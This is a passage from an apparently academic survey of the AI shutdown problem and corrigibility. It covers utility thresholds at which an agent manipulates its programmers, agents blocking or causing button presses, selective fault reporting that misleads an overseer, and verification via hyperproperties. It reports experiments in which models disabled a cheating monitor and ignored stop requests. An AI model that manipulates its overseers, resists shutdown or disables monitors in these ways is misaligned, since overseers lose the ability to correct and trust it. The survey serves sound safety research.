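The classes in the last column do not apply to the conditions themselves. "U must not incentivize preventing a press" is about the formula U, which can violate it even if the agent never gets a chance to touch the button. The fifth condition is also much stronger than finishing the task, because judging whether an agent maximizes U_N requires comparing its expected result with those of everything else it could have done.

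### A threshold for manipulation

Soares and colleagues study these conditions in a model with three steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, with a probability that depends on the agent's action.
3. The agent sees whether they pressed it and takes a final action, which can be to shut down.

If nobody presses the button, the agent's payoff is the value of its actions under U_N. If somebody does, its payoff is c for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent therefore shuts down after a press whatever the value of c, which meets condition 1, but the difficulty is in its first action.

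Suppose the default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and leads to a press with probability 0.5. A manipulative action, such as hiding a fault from the programmers, is worth only 9 but lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. The expected utilities are

- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- manipulation: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Manipulation has the higher expected utility whenever c is below 7.75. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that such a threshold always exists, and gives the formula

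ζ = v − p · χ / δ

where v is the value of the manipulative action (9), p is the probability of no press after the default action (0.5), χ is the cost of manipulating (1), and δ is the resulting increase in the probability of no press (0.4). This gives 9 − 0.5 × 1 / 0.4 = 7.75.

An agent with c = 7 therefore manipulates its programmers even though U_N ranks manipulation below the default. It does so because manipulation lowers its utility by only 1, while a button press would lower it by more.

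Setting c too high produces the opposite fault. Suppose another action is worth 9 and raises the probability of a press to 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9c, which exceeds that of the default action when c is above 10.25. The agent then tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach its button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers would press it.

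The agent leaves the button alone when c is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as the penalty for influencing the programmers shrinks. If either kind of influence carries a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. As the penalty approaches zero, only c = 10 remains, where the agent values shutdown and carrying on equally.

### Utility indifference

A fixed payoff does not stay correct for long. If the agent wins a lottery and its default action becomes worth 20, a payoff of 10 again gives it a reason to prevent a press. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the payoff to match. In the paper's version, an agent that sees a press receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

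f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E[… | …; a] is the expected value after action a, given a press or the lack of one. Suppose U_S is 1 if the agent shuts down. For the default action, f = 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent expects a utility of 10 with or without a press. For the manipulative action, f = 9 − 1 = 8, so it expects 9 either way. The probability of a press no longer affects the choice, and the agent prefers the default action however small the loss from manipulation. It still shuts down after a press, because f doesn't depend on what it does in the last step.

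Soares and colleagues show that the correction also cancels incentives that the programmers want. For example, an agent might be writing control software for construction machines, where including a working stop function would lower U_N by 0.01. Leaving the function out might lower U_S by 1,000 after a button press, but f would rise by 1,000 to compensate. So the agent leaves it out, which violates condition 4.

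The agent also plans as though nobody will press the button. In the paper's example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it assumes no press and the absence of a press now implies heads. It therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown half the time, which violates condition 3. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates condition 2. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they consider the problem with the construction machines harder to fix.

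### One run, two incentives

Two agents with fixed payoffs, one with c = 7 and one with c = 10, behave identically when manipulation reduces their utility by 5 instead of 1. The threshold is then 5 − 0.5 × 5 / 0.4 = −1.25, so both take the default action, shutting down if somebody presses the button and carrying on with the task if nobody does. They produce the same runs with the same probabilities, and the trees of their possible futures are identical, so no trace property, hyperproperty or tree property can distinguish them. They differ only in what they would do in another situation. If manipulation reduced their utility by only 1, only the agent with c = 7 would manipulate its programmers.

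An agent can also block its button without any incentive to do so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips and builds a factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only shutdown button. This run violates a ban on covering the button, even though the agent would have left the button alone if it had been somewhere else. Thornley recommends giving such an agent several shutdown mechanisms, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by accident. An accidental obstruction is as bad as sabotage for an overseer who urgently needs the button, so a condition on incentives can't replace a ban on blocking it.

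Even the mathematical description of a manipulative action in Theorem 1 covers some innocent actions. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new agent corrigible. This gives it somewhat less utility under U_N and may reassure the programmers enough that they are less likely to press the button, but they want the agent to do exactly this.

### Penalties on listed acts

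Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of subtracting utility for deception, for blocking the button, and for building agents without buttons, because the original incentive remains. They compare such penalties to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goal still gains by convincing them that the goal is correct. If it is penalized for every act that meets the definition of deception, it has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition. They consider this search dangerous even if it finds nothing.

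A grid world in *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how a penalty can replace one way of avoiding shutdown with another. To reach its target, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. With no penalty or reward for its response, it ignores the request. If the designer penalizes ignoring requests, the agent's best route includes a detour to a button that disables them. If the designer rewards accepting requests, the agent returns to the tile to trigger more. The designer could also ban the detour, but that would work only in a world this small.

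In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) applies the objection to training. Developers could lower an agent's reward each time it blocked a person's access to the button until it stopped doing so. But they could not tell whether it had learned an aversion to interfering in general or only to the methods seen in training. It might still build a decoy button or make threats. They also could not measure how strong the aversion was, and an unusually large gain might outweigh it.

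### What a verifier can check

One reply is that only an agent's behavior can be checked or do harm, so if the agent always halts within its deadline, its overseer may not care why. Thornley's 2025 paper builds this view into its definitions. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Biyani and colleagues likewise score a model only on whether it stops. They also sort the reasons models gave for continuing, but don't treat them as proof of motive. In 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for AI agents, the model called the stop request suspicious, and in 22.0% it put the task first. In both cases the log contains a request followed by more work. An overseer should judge the two cases differently, because an agent ought to ignore a forged stop command.

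A tester can separate some of these reasons by changing the situation. When Biyani and colleagues sent requests that the models could not verify, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, but it always stopped when it could check a signature. This suggests that doubts about who had sent the request explain much of its refusal. Doubt cannot explain every case, though, because in tests based on recorded sessions with software developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

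The same method would expose the agent with c = 7, which would manipulate if a tester lowered the utility penalty for manipulation from 5 to 1. If the tester knows the penalty, seeing the agent manipulate even once is good evidence of a bad incentive. But no number of tests without manipulation can rule out a bad incentive, because the penalty might be smaller in the next situation, or the agent might recognize the test. A designer who knows U exactly can calculate the incentive instead, as in Theorem 1. Developers of neural networks usually can't, because nobody can read a utility function out of a trained network.

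### Thornley's conditions and theorems

In Thornley's 2024 version of the shutdown problem, the conditions apply to the agent instead of to U. The agent must shut down when the button is pressed, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise act competently. This doesn't change how the shutdown requirement is classified, and competence still depends on how the agent's results compare with what it could have achieved.

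The ban on trying to prevent or cause a press is closer to a rule about behavior. In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the button alone, lower the probability of a press (Prevent), or raise it (Cause). Once a designer has labeled the actions this way, "the agent never chooses Prevent" is a safety property. However, the labels are defined by the agent's own probability estimates, which a log doesn't record.

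Thornley's three theorems show how easily an agent comes to choose Prevent or Cause. The First Theorem assumes six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and wants a higher chance of getting what it prefers. An agent that meets all six reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the outcome where the button isn't pressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome where the button is pressed.

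By the Second Theorem, a useful agent will often have such a preference. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. For example, an agent might be able to discover zero to five facts in either a short or a long run, and always prefer more facts when the length is the same. It can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run, because the long runs all differ in value. So of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, it is indifferent in at most six and has a preference in at least 30.

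The Third Theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. The theorem implies that it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents would give up more to prevent shutdown, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

These results apply to more kinds of agent than the 2015 theorems, which assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the assumptions. Thornley's 2025 proposal gives up completeness. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition called POST. Together with further assumptions, this implies that it never pays to change how long it is likely to run. Thornley illustrates the effect with an agent that makes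 paperclips:

| Action | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST compares the two actions separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

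POST requires a pattern of choices, some of them random, across many situations. No single run contains the whole pattern, so POST does not turn the ban on resistance into a safety or liveness property. Thorstad also objects to how much agents lose by following it. In experiments with this approach, agents chose at random between a short game and a longer one with more coins to collect. The more coins the longer game contains, the more such an agent loses by sometimes choosing the shorter one.

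### Requests in particular circumstances

Thorstad replaces the button with a request, which does not change how any condition is classified. Without a ban on causing shutdown, condition 3 disappears. Thorstad also limits the requirements to stated circumstances C. If a log records whether C holds, G((*commanded* ∧ C) ⇒ F≤d *halted*) is still a safety property.

Thorstad is most concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A requirement on runs that covers only these circumstances forbids an agent to ignore a stop command when a catastrophe follows. This is a safety property, but the first prefix that proves a violation already contains the catastrophe. If "would lead" instead refers to what would have happened had the agent carried on, the requirement isn't a trace property. An overseer who wants a warning needs the version without the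 restriction, which an agent violates as soon as it misses the deadline.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the information an agent gets from a stop request. People who urgently ask a system to stop probably have a reason, so an agent that cares about them should lower its estimate of the value of continuing. Suppose a request in the 2015 model reduces the value of every first action by 5. The threshold for manipulation then falls from 7.75 to 2.75, and the agent with c = 7 no longer has an incentive to prevent a button press.

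The argument depends on what the agent cares about. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about its utility function but knows that it should maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects catastrophe must show that future agents will care this little about human preferences, and that the difficulty of perfect alignment does not show this.

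### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* precisely defines "must not incentivize". It defines updates as changes to the agent's goal, including shutdown, that people request through designated channels. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every such update never changes which actions are best. This definition compares the actual world with an altered one, so it is still neither a safety nor a liveness property. But a verifier can calculate whether a goal meets it, given a complete model of a small enough environment.

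The transformation, which works for almost any goal, has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
2. Score each action by what the original goal would expect from it if the agent refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that score as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses updates, and ignore all later rewards.
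4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

In the grid world, suppose the target is worth 10, a shutdown request comes half the time, and the detour to disable requests costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse any that come | 9 | 9 |
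| Disable requests first, accept any that come | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses the request. If refusing were banned, it would disable requests first, since 9 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts the request. The transformation meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the 2015 paper, and an extended version covers new agents. The transformation does not discourage an agent from preventing requests when doing so has no downside for the agent, so engineers would have to ensure that every way of preventing them has one.

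In an experiment, three language models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating in their reasoning. When the models had the information needed to disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, although they still tried to cheat about as often. The prompt changed what the models did in this experiment, but showing that they had acquired a corrigible goal would require knowing what they would do in other situations.

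### Agents that aim at shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown the agent's main goal, an idea Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also explored. In the 2015 model, this means deliberately setting c above 10.25. To keep the agent useful, Conitzer gives it an ordinary task as a secondary goal and puts the shutdown button where a weak agent can't reach it.

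The button lies between two sandboxes, barriers that separate a program from the rest of the world. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that any agent with worrying abilities can escape it and press the button. For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access could shut itself down immediately.

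This proposal drops condition 3, and the agent no longer has a reason to violate condition 2. The main requirement becomes that an agent able to reach the button presses it "gracefully and quickly":

G(*reachable* ⇒ F≤d (*halted* ∧ *safe*))

This is bounded halting with an opportunity in place of a command, so it is a safety property. Without "quickly" it would be a liveness property, which would allow the agent to postpone its shutdown while it made major changes to the world to ensure that the shutdown would succeed. Conitzer worries about this behavior.

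Conitzer also gives an informal proof that developers will never create a dangerous AI, which is a safety property of the developers' conduct. The proof assumes that an AI needs less ability to escape the inner sandbox than to be dangerous, and that developers will first test an AI that can escape but is not yet dangerous. It also assumes that this AI will press the button immediately and that the developers will then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Instead of stopping, developers might reinforce the inner sandbox after each shutdown, until an agent found it easier to manipulate a person than to reach its button.

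## Not manipulating the overseer

An agent that always halts on command can still avoid shutdown by influencing whether anyone gives the command. The 2015 definition of corrigibility therefore requires that an agent not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. But a manipulative act may look innocent on its own. To recognize it, an observer must know what the overseer would have decided if the agent had acted differently, and a single run shows only the actual decision.

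### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define shutdown instructability, a version of corrigibility that covers the overseer's decision as well as the agent's response to it. In their running example, developers have trained a chatbot to keep a person talking for as long as possible. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window if the person does ask.

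The model has five steps:

1. The agent makes a first decision.
2. The human requests shutdown (H = 0) or lets the agent continue (H = 1).
3. The agent makes a second decision.
4. The system, including any agents it has created, shuts down (S = 0) or does not (S = 1).
5. The human receives a utility U, with zero as the neutral level.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. In the formulas, k is everything the human knows when deciding, and U_off is the utility the human would get if the system shut down.

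- *obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down on request. The notation do(H = 0) means that someone sets the request from outside, so obedience also covers requests that this human would never make.
- *vigilance*: if E[U | k] < E[U_off | k], then H = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, it is better on average than continuing. The agent has to ensure this with probability 1.
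- *caution*: E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down does not leave the human below the neutral level.

Together these conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average, or E[U] ≥ 0. The proof sorts situations by what the human knows:

1. If shutdown is better on average, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets U_off.
2. In every other situation, the human's expected utility is at least that of shutdown.
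3. So E[U] ≥ E[U_off], which caution makes at least zero.

Caution rules out an agent avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the overseer loses 10 units of utility if the agent continues, but would lose 20 if it shut down, because the agent has dismantled the backup system. A vigilant overseer then has no reason to request shutdown.

Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to Alexander Turner's idea of "non-obstruction". A non-obstructive agent leaves people no worse off than shutdown would, even if their wishes and requests change, provided that the change leaves them vigilant. An agent can produce good results without meeting this condition. One version of the chatbot manipulates the person's request, works out what the person really wants, and then does the opposite of the request. It is useful because it shuts down whenever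 it should, but if the person came to want simple obedience, it would leave them with a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

### How a true report can mislead

Manipulation enters through vigilance, because this condition depends on what the human knows, and the agent's first decision can change that. Suppose an agent runs a pumping station and reports faults to an overseer, who stops it if it reports at least two. The station has three faults. Two possible runs are:

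| Run | Real faults | Faults reported | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 3 | 3 | stop |
| Selective report | 3 | 1 | continue |

Neither run contains a false statement, so a truthfulness rule, which some designs rank above the agent's task, would allow both. If the log records the real faults, a reader can see that the selective report left out two of them. But omissions are not always manipulation, since overseers often ask for summaries. This omission matters because a full report would have led to a shutdown, which a reader can see only by comparing the runs.

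Whether vigilance rules out the selective report depends on how often the station has three faults. Suppose it has three in 10% of cases and one in the rest. Letting the agent continue is worth 4 with one fault and −10 with three, and stopping it is worth 0. If the agent reports every fault, the overseer stops it when there are three, so the average value is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the agent always reports one fault, the average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The overseer learns nothing from a report that never varies, so it should still expect 2.6 from letting the agent continue. Since this is more than 0, a vigilant overseer need not stop the agent. The agent therefore meets all three conditions, although it hides two faults whenever there are three.

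If the station has three faults in half of all cases, the expected value after a report of one fault is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. A vigilant overseer would stop the agent, but this overseer waits for two reported faults, so the agent fails the test. The agent fails whenever the station has three faults in more than two of every seven cases.

Carey and Everitt state that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because it averages over all cases that look the same to the overseer. It rules out withholding information only if the overseer would do better on average to stop the agent, given what they know. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible if the agent does enough good to outweigh them. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating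 people into giving it more computing power.

The averaging also means that vigilance is not a trace property, because removing runs can destroy it. If the runs with one real fault were removed, every report of one fault would come from a station with three faults, and an overseer who let the agent continue would no longer be vigilant.

### The same facts, the same decision

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a computer security property stating that one party does not influence another. As Clarkson and Schneider restate it, removing all the commands of users with high security clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe. The low users therefore cannot learn any secrets from the outputs they see. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, describes noninterference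 more generally as a requirement that no action in one domain can influence later observations in another.

For shutdown, the agent's messages replace the secret commands, and the overseer's decision replaces the public output. The mathematics is the same, although the aim is to protect a decision instead of a secret.

One simple version, which I will call the two-run requirement, is that any two runs with the same facts must lead to the same decision. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this because each of its formulas describes a single run. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced a logic called HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over runs. If the facts are fixed at the start, the requirement is

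∀π ∀π′: *facts*_π = *facts*_π′ ⇒ G(*stop*_π ⇔ *stop*_π′)

where π and π′ are runs of the system and *stop* means that the overseer has ordered a stop.

Clarkson and Schneider extend the tests for safety and liveness to hyperproperties, which are requirements on a system's whole set of runs. The extended tests use a finite set of prefixes instead of one prefix. A hyperproperty is a *safety hyperproperty* if every system that violates it has some finite set of prefixes such that neither continuing them nor adding other runs can repair the violation. It is a *liveness hyperproperty* if every finite set of prefixes could come from some system that satisfies it.

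The two-run requirement is a "2-safety" hyperproperty, meaning that two prefixes are always enough to refute it. In the example, the overseer has ordered a stop by step 4 after the full report but not after the selective one. Both runs began with the same faults, so this difference violates the requirement, and nothing that happens later or in other runs can undo the violation.

The formula compares the runs step by step, so it counts even a one-step delay in the overseer's decision as a violation. A designer can avoid this by comparing only the decisions in force at a fixed review date. Without a date, the requirement might be that if one run ends in a decision, the other must end in the same one. An agent could then violate it by sending the overseer new material to read forever. Finite prefixes of the two runs can't prove this violation, because the overseer may still decide, so the requirement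 is not a safety hyperproperty. It is not a liveness hyperproperty either, because once the final decisions in the two runs differ, no continuation can satisfy it. Clarkson and Schneider obtain the same result for a version of noninterference that covers programs that may never terminate.

A verifier can prove a 2-safety requirement by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one system. For the pumping station, the two copies start with the same faults, and the verifier looks for an invariant which ensures that their decisions agree. This reduces the problem to an ordinary safety proof, but if the original system has N states, the pair can have up to N². *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) describes software that applies this method to circuits.

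Applying it to shutdown would require a model of the overseer, and nobody has a complete model of a person. The alternative is to observe real decisions. Finkbeiner explains that a monitor for such a requirement has to compare each new run with earlier ones, because a single run may not contain the violation. But an overseer who has read the full report will remember it when they see the selective one, so a tester can't give the same person the same case twice. Using two people avoids this problem, but they might decide differently even after reading the same report.

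### When only a matching run has to exist

The two-run requirement has a gap. An agent that always reports exactly one fault satisfies it, because its system has no run with a full report to compare. Goguen and Meseguer's version avoids the gap by comparing each run with one in which the commands are absent. Applied to the overseer, it requires that for every run there be some run with the same facts and the same decision in which the agent sent nothing:

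∀π ∃π′: G(*silent*_π′ ∧ *facts*_π = *facts*_π′ ∧ (*stop*_π ⇔ *stop*_π′))

If the whole system is deterministic, the facts and the agent's messages determine the overseer's decision. Two prefixes, one with the message and one without, can then refute the non-manipulation requirement. But if the overseer may decide differently given the same facts and messages, the requirement is a liveness hyperproperty.

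For example, suppose a tester observes 1,000 silent runs with three faults, and the overseer never stops the agent. In another run, the overseer receives a full report and stops it. These observations don't refute the requirement, because the next silent run might end in a stop. Clarkson and Schneider prove the same for a family of security policies that require matching runs to exist. No finite set of observations can refute these policies, because any missing run might still appear. A complete finite model of the system can refute them, because it includes every possible run.

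This requirement is also easy to satisfy. If the overseer would stop a silent agent once in a million times, the matching run exists, even though the agent's report made a stop almost certain.

### When the overseer's choice is random

Suppose that, with three faults present, the overseer stops the agent with probability 0.9 after a full report and 0.3 after a selective one. The two-run requirement fails for any overseer who decides at random, even if the agent always sends the same report. The matching-run requirement holds as long as both decisions remain possible when the agent is silent. Neither can measure the drop from 0.9 to 0.3, so the requirement has to compare probabilities:

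P(*stop* | facts, report) is the same for every report the agent could send.

Clarkson and Schneider classify a similar condition, probabilistic noninterference, as a safety hyperproperty for finite-state systems. However, the states in their model record the probabilities, so an observer can read them from the runs. A tester who sees only the overseer's decisions has to estimate the probabilities.

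Xu (2026) proves in *The Oversight Gap* that if the same outcomes are possible in both conditions, no finite sample can establish a difference with certainty; the tester can only make errors unlikely. The number of repetitions needed in each condition to detect a gap of ε between the probabilities grows in proportion to 1/ε². Leaving out the constant factor, a gap of 0.6 takes about three repetitions, a gap of 0.05 about 400, and a gap of 0.01 about 10,000. Since each repetition needs an overseer who has not seen the case before, a tester has little chance of catching an agent that shifts each decision by one percentage point.

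### Which influence is legitimate

The main objection to noninterference is that honest information *should* change the overseer's decision. An overseer who hears nothing lets the faulty pumping station run, while one who receives the full report stops it. A requirement that compares the report with silence therefore rules out the report, even though the overseer wants the agent to provide it. Such a requirement is certain to be met only if the overseer ignores the agent. The theorem on manipulative actions in the 2015 paper has a similar problem, because its description of those actions also fits some innocent ones. A workable requirement has to allow some influence, and researchers have proposed several ways to decide which kinds to allow.

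Security researchers met this problem with secrets that a program has to reveal in part. A password checker, for instance, must disclose whether the password is correct. Clarkson and colleagues write a formula that allows this one fact to affect the output and nothing else about the secret. The equivalent for the overseer lets the decision depend on which faults the agent reports:

∀π ∀π′: (*facts*_π = *facts*_π′ ∧ X(*reported*_π = *reported*_π′)) ⇒ G(*stop*_π ⇔ *stop*_π′)

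Here the agent reports in the step after the start. The property requires the overseer to make the same decision in any two runs where the agent reports the same faults, however flattering or alarming the wording. This is still a 2-safety property, but it allows selective reporting, because the overseer may decide differently when the agent reports one fault instead of three. A designer would therefore also require the agent to report every fault it finds, which is a safety property if there is a deadline. The designer still has to define what counts as a fault. If every scratch on a pipe counts, the agent can hide three serious faults among 10,000 trivial ones. Limiting the report to important faults requires a definition of "important".

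Another approach is to look at how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can use reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often works covertly to bypass that evaluation. Subliminal pressure would count as manipulation under this distinction, but it is unclear whether the selective report would. The overseer consciously evaluates a true reason and draws a sensible conclusion from it, but doesn't know that there are other reasons.

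*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds a condition about who benefits. It describes the worrying case as one where an assistant subverts people's rational deliberation in a way that isn't transparent and can be expected to favor the AI, its designers or a third party. This description fits the selective report better if the agent gains from continuing. But the book treats covertness as common in manipulation, though neither necessary nor sufficient for it, so it doesn't give a verifier a test to apply.

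If influence is judged by who benefits, the same message can be acceptable in one case and manipulative in another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges a person to stand up. The nudge supports the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's requirements. The two cases would look the same in a log that recorded only the nudge.

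*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It reports no consensus on how to combine them. A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) tells each organization to define its own criteria for separating legitimate influence from manipulation, and then to monitor interactions against them.

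If a designer removes the agent's incentive to influence the overseer at all, they might not need to define legitimate influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt apply this idea to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify goals for and easy to influence harmfully. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent may still change those beliefs as a side effect, but it has no incentive to steer them. This is safe only if such undirected side effects do little damage.

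Causal indifference, a related method for shutdown, has the agent plan for both possible requests while ignoring its own effect on which one the human makes. The agent then gains nothing by either hiding or reporting faults. Suppose writing up each fault takes the agent a little effort and it must report at least one. It will report only one, leaving the overseer as badly informed as if the agent had meant to mislead them. Carey and Everitt identify this failure to inform the human as a weakness of the method.

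Vigilance can also serve as the standard, since it permits any influence that leaves the human asking for shutdown when they should. But the formula contains the human's true utility function U, and corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the designer has got U wrong. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew U could build an agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for shutdown requests. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1.

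### Why a narrower system can be worse

Developers often begin with a design that leaves some choices open and settle them later, which computer scientists call refinement. Refinement removes runs and adds none, so it preserves every trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program freely chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer refines the program to always output the secret bit, the original still allows every run of the new version, but the new version reveals the secret.

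The same thing can happen with an agent's reports. Suppose the agent gains from continuing in some runs, because it has unfinished work, and has no such stake in others. The designer requires that the stake not affect which decisions are possible. For every run, there must be another with the same faults and the same decision in which the agent's stake is different. With three faults present, the design allows four runs, and training leaves two of them:

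| Agent's stake | Faults reported | Decision | Allowed by the design | Left after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | stop | yes | yes |
| None | 1 | continue | yes | no |
| Gains from continuing | 3 | stop | yes | no |
| Gains from continuing | 1 | continue | yes | yes |

The original design meets the requirement because each decision can occur with either stake. The trained agent, however, reports everything when it has no stake and conceals two faults when it has one. The run in which the overseer lets it continue no longer has a matching run with the other stake, so the trained agent fails the requirement. It still has every trace property that the designer proved of the original design, including "every statement is true".

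Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves safety hyperproperties, so removing runs can't create a pair that violates the two-run requirement. But the design in the table violates that requirement from the start, since it allows both decisions for the same faults. A designer can therefore use a strict requirement that refinement preserves, or a permissive one that someone has to recheck after each round of training.

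### Restricting what the agent may say

Given these difficulties, a designer may prefer to replace the comparison between runs with a stricter rule that a single log can refute. Clarkson and Schneider mention this option for response times, where a limit on the longest response can replace a limit on the mean. For an agent's messages, the equivalent is

G(*send* ⇒ *approved*)

Sending only approved messages is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking all other messages. This excludes flattery and threats if nobody approves them. However, the selective report would probably be approved, because it is a true statement about a real fault.

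The approval has to cover the whole report to exclude the selective report. Suppose ordinary software fills in a fixed form from the station's fault log at a fixed time, and the agent may send only that form. The same facts then always produce the same report and, if the overseer decides consistently, the same decision. The two-run requirement therefore follows from a rule that anyone can check in one run. The agent must not be able to alter the fault log, because it could then control the report by deleting entries.

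With the form, the overseer loses most of what a capable agent could tell them. The form covers only the faults its designers thought of, so the agent can't warn of a danger that has no box. The overseer also can't ask the agent to explain an entry. Adding a space for comments would solve both problems, but it would also give the agent a new way to manipulate the overseer.

A rule about timing would avoid having to judge what messages say. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may not write to the network after it has read a file, which prevents it from sending out the file whatever the file contains. Similarly, an agent could lose the right to contact its overseer once a shutdown review begins:

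G(*review* ⇒ (¬*send* W *decided*))

This is a safety property too. It would keep the agent from arguing its case, but also from reporting a fault it discovered during the review. The agent could still manipulate the overseer before the review.

Another option is to limit how much information the agent can convey. An agent that chooses one of eight approved reports conveys at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. Clarkson and Schneider show that a limit on how many bits a program leaks over repeated experiments can be a safety hyperproperty. Such a limit might hinder an agent that needs a long conversation to persuade someone. But the overseer's choice between stopping and continuing is only one bit, and in the pumping station example a choice between two reports was enough to determine it.

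An overseer can also create a comparison within a single run by recording a provisional decision before reading the agent's comments. If the final decision differs, the log shows that it changed after the comments arrived. The designer could then require a second person to approve any change from stopping to continuing, while letting a change from continuing to stopping take effect at once. "No unapproved change to continuing" is a safety property, and it does not restrict what the agent may say. Enforcing it takes some time and requires a second reviewer to judge whether the agent's comments were a good reason to change the decision. It does not protect against an agent that wants to be shut down.

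## A corrigible agent with ranked objectives and a finite horizon

Most proposals for corrigible agents meet only some of the requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Aran Nayebi, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025; workshop version 2026) combines obedience, switch access, truthfulness and low impact in one design and proves theorems about it. Only some of the design's objectives are safety properties. The theorems give strong guarantees for an agent that follows the objectives perfectly, but much weaker ones for an agent that has learned them with small errors.

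### The off-switch game

Nayebi builds on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know whether its overseer would want it. It has three possible moves:

- act at once, which disables the off switch;
- wait, so that the overseer can allow the action or switch the agent off;
- switch itself off.

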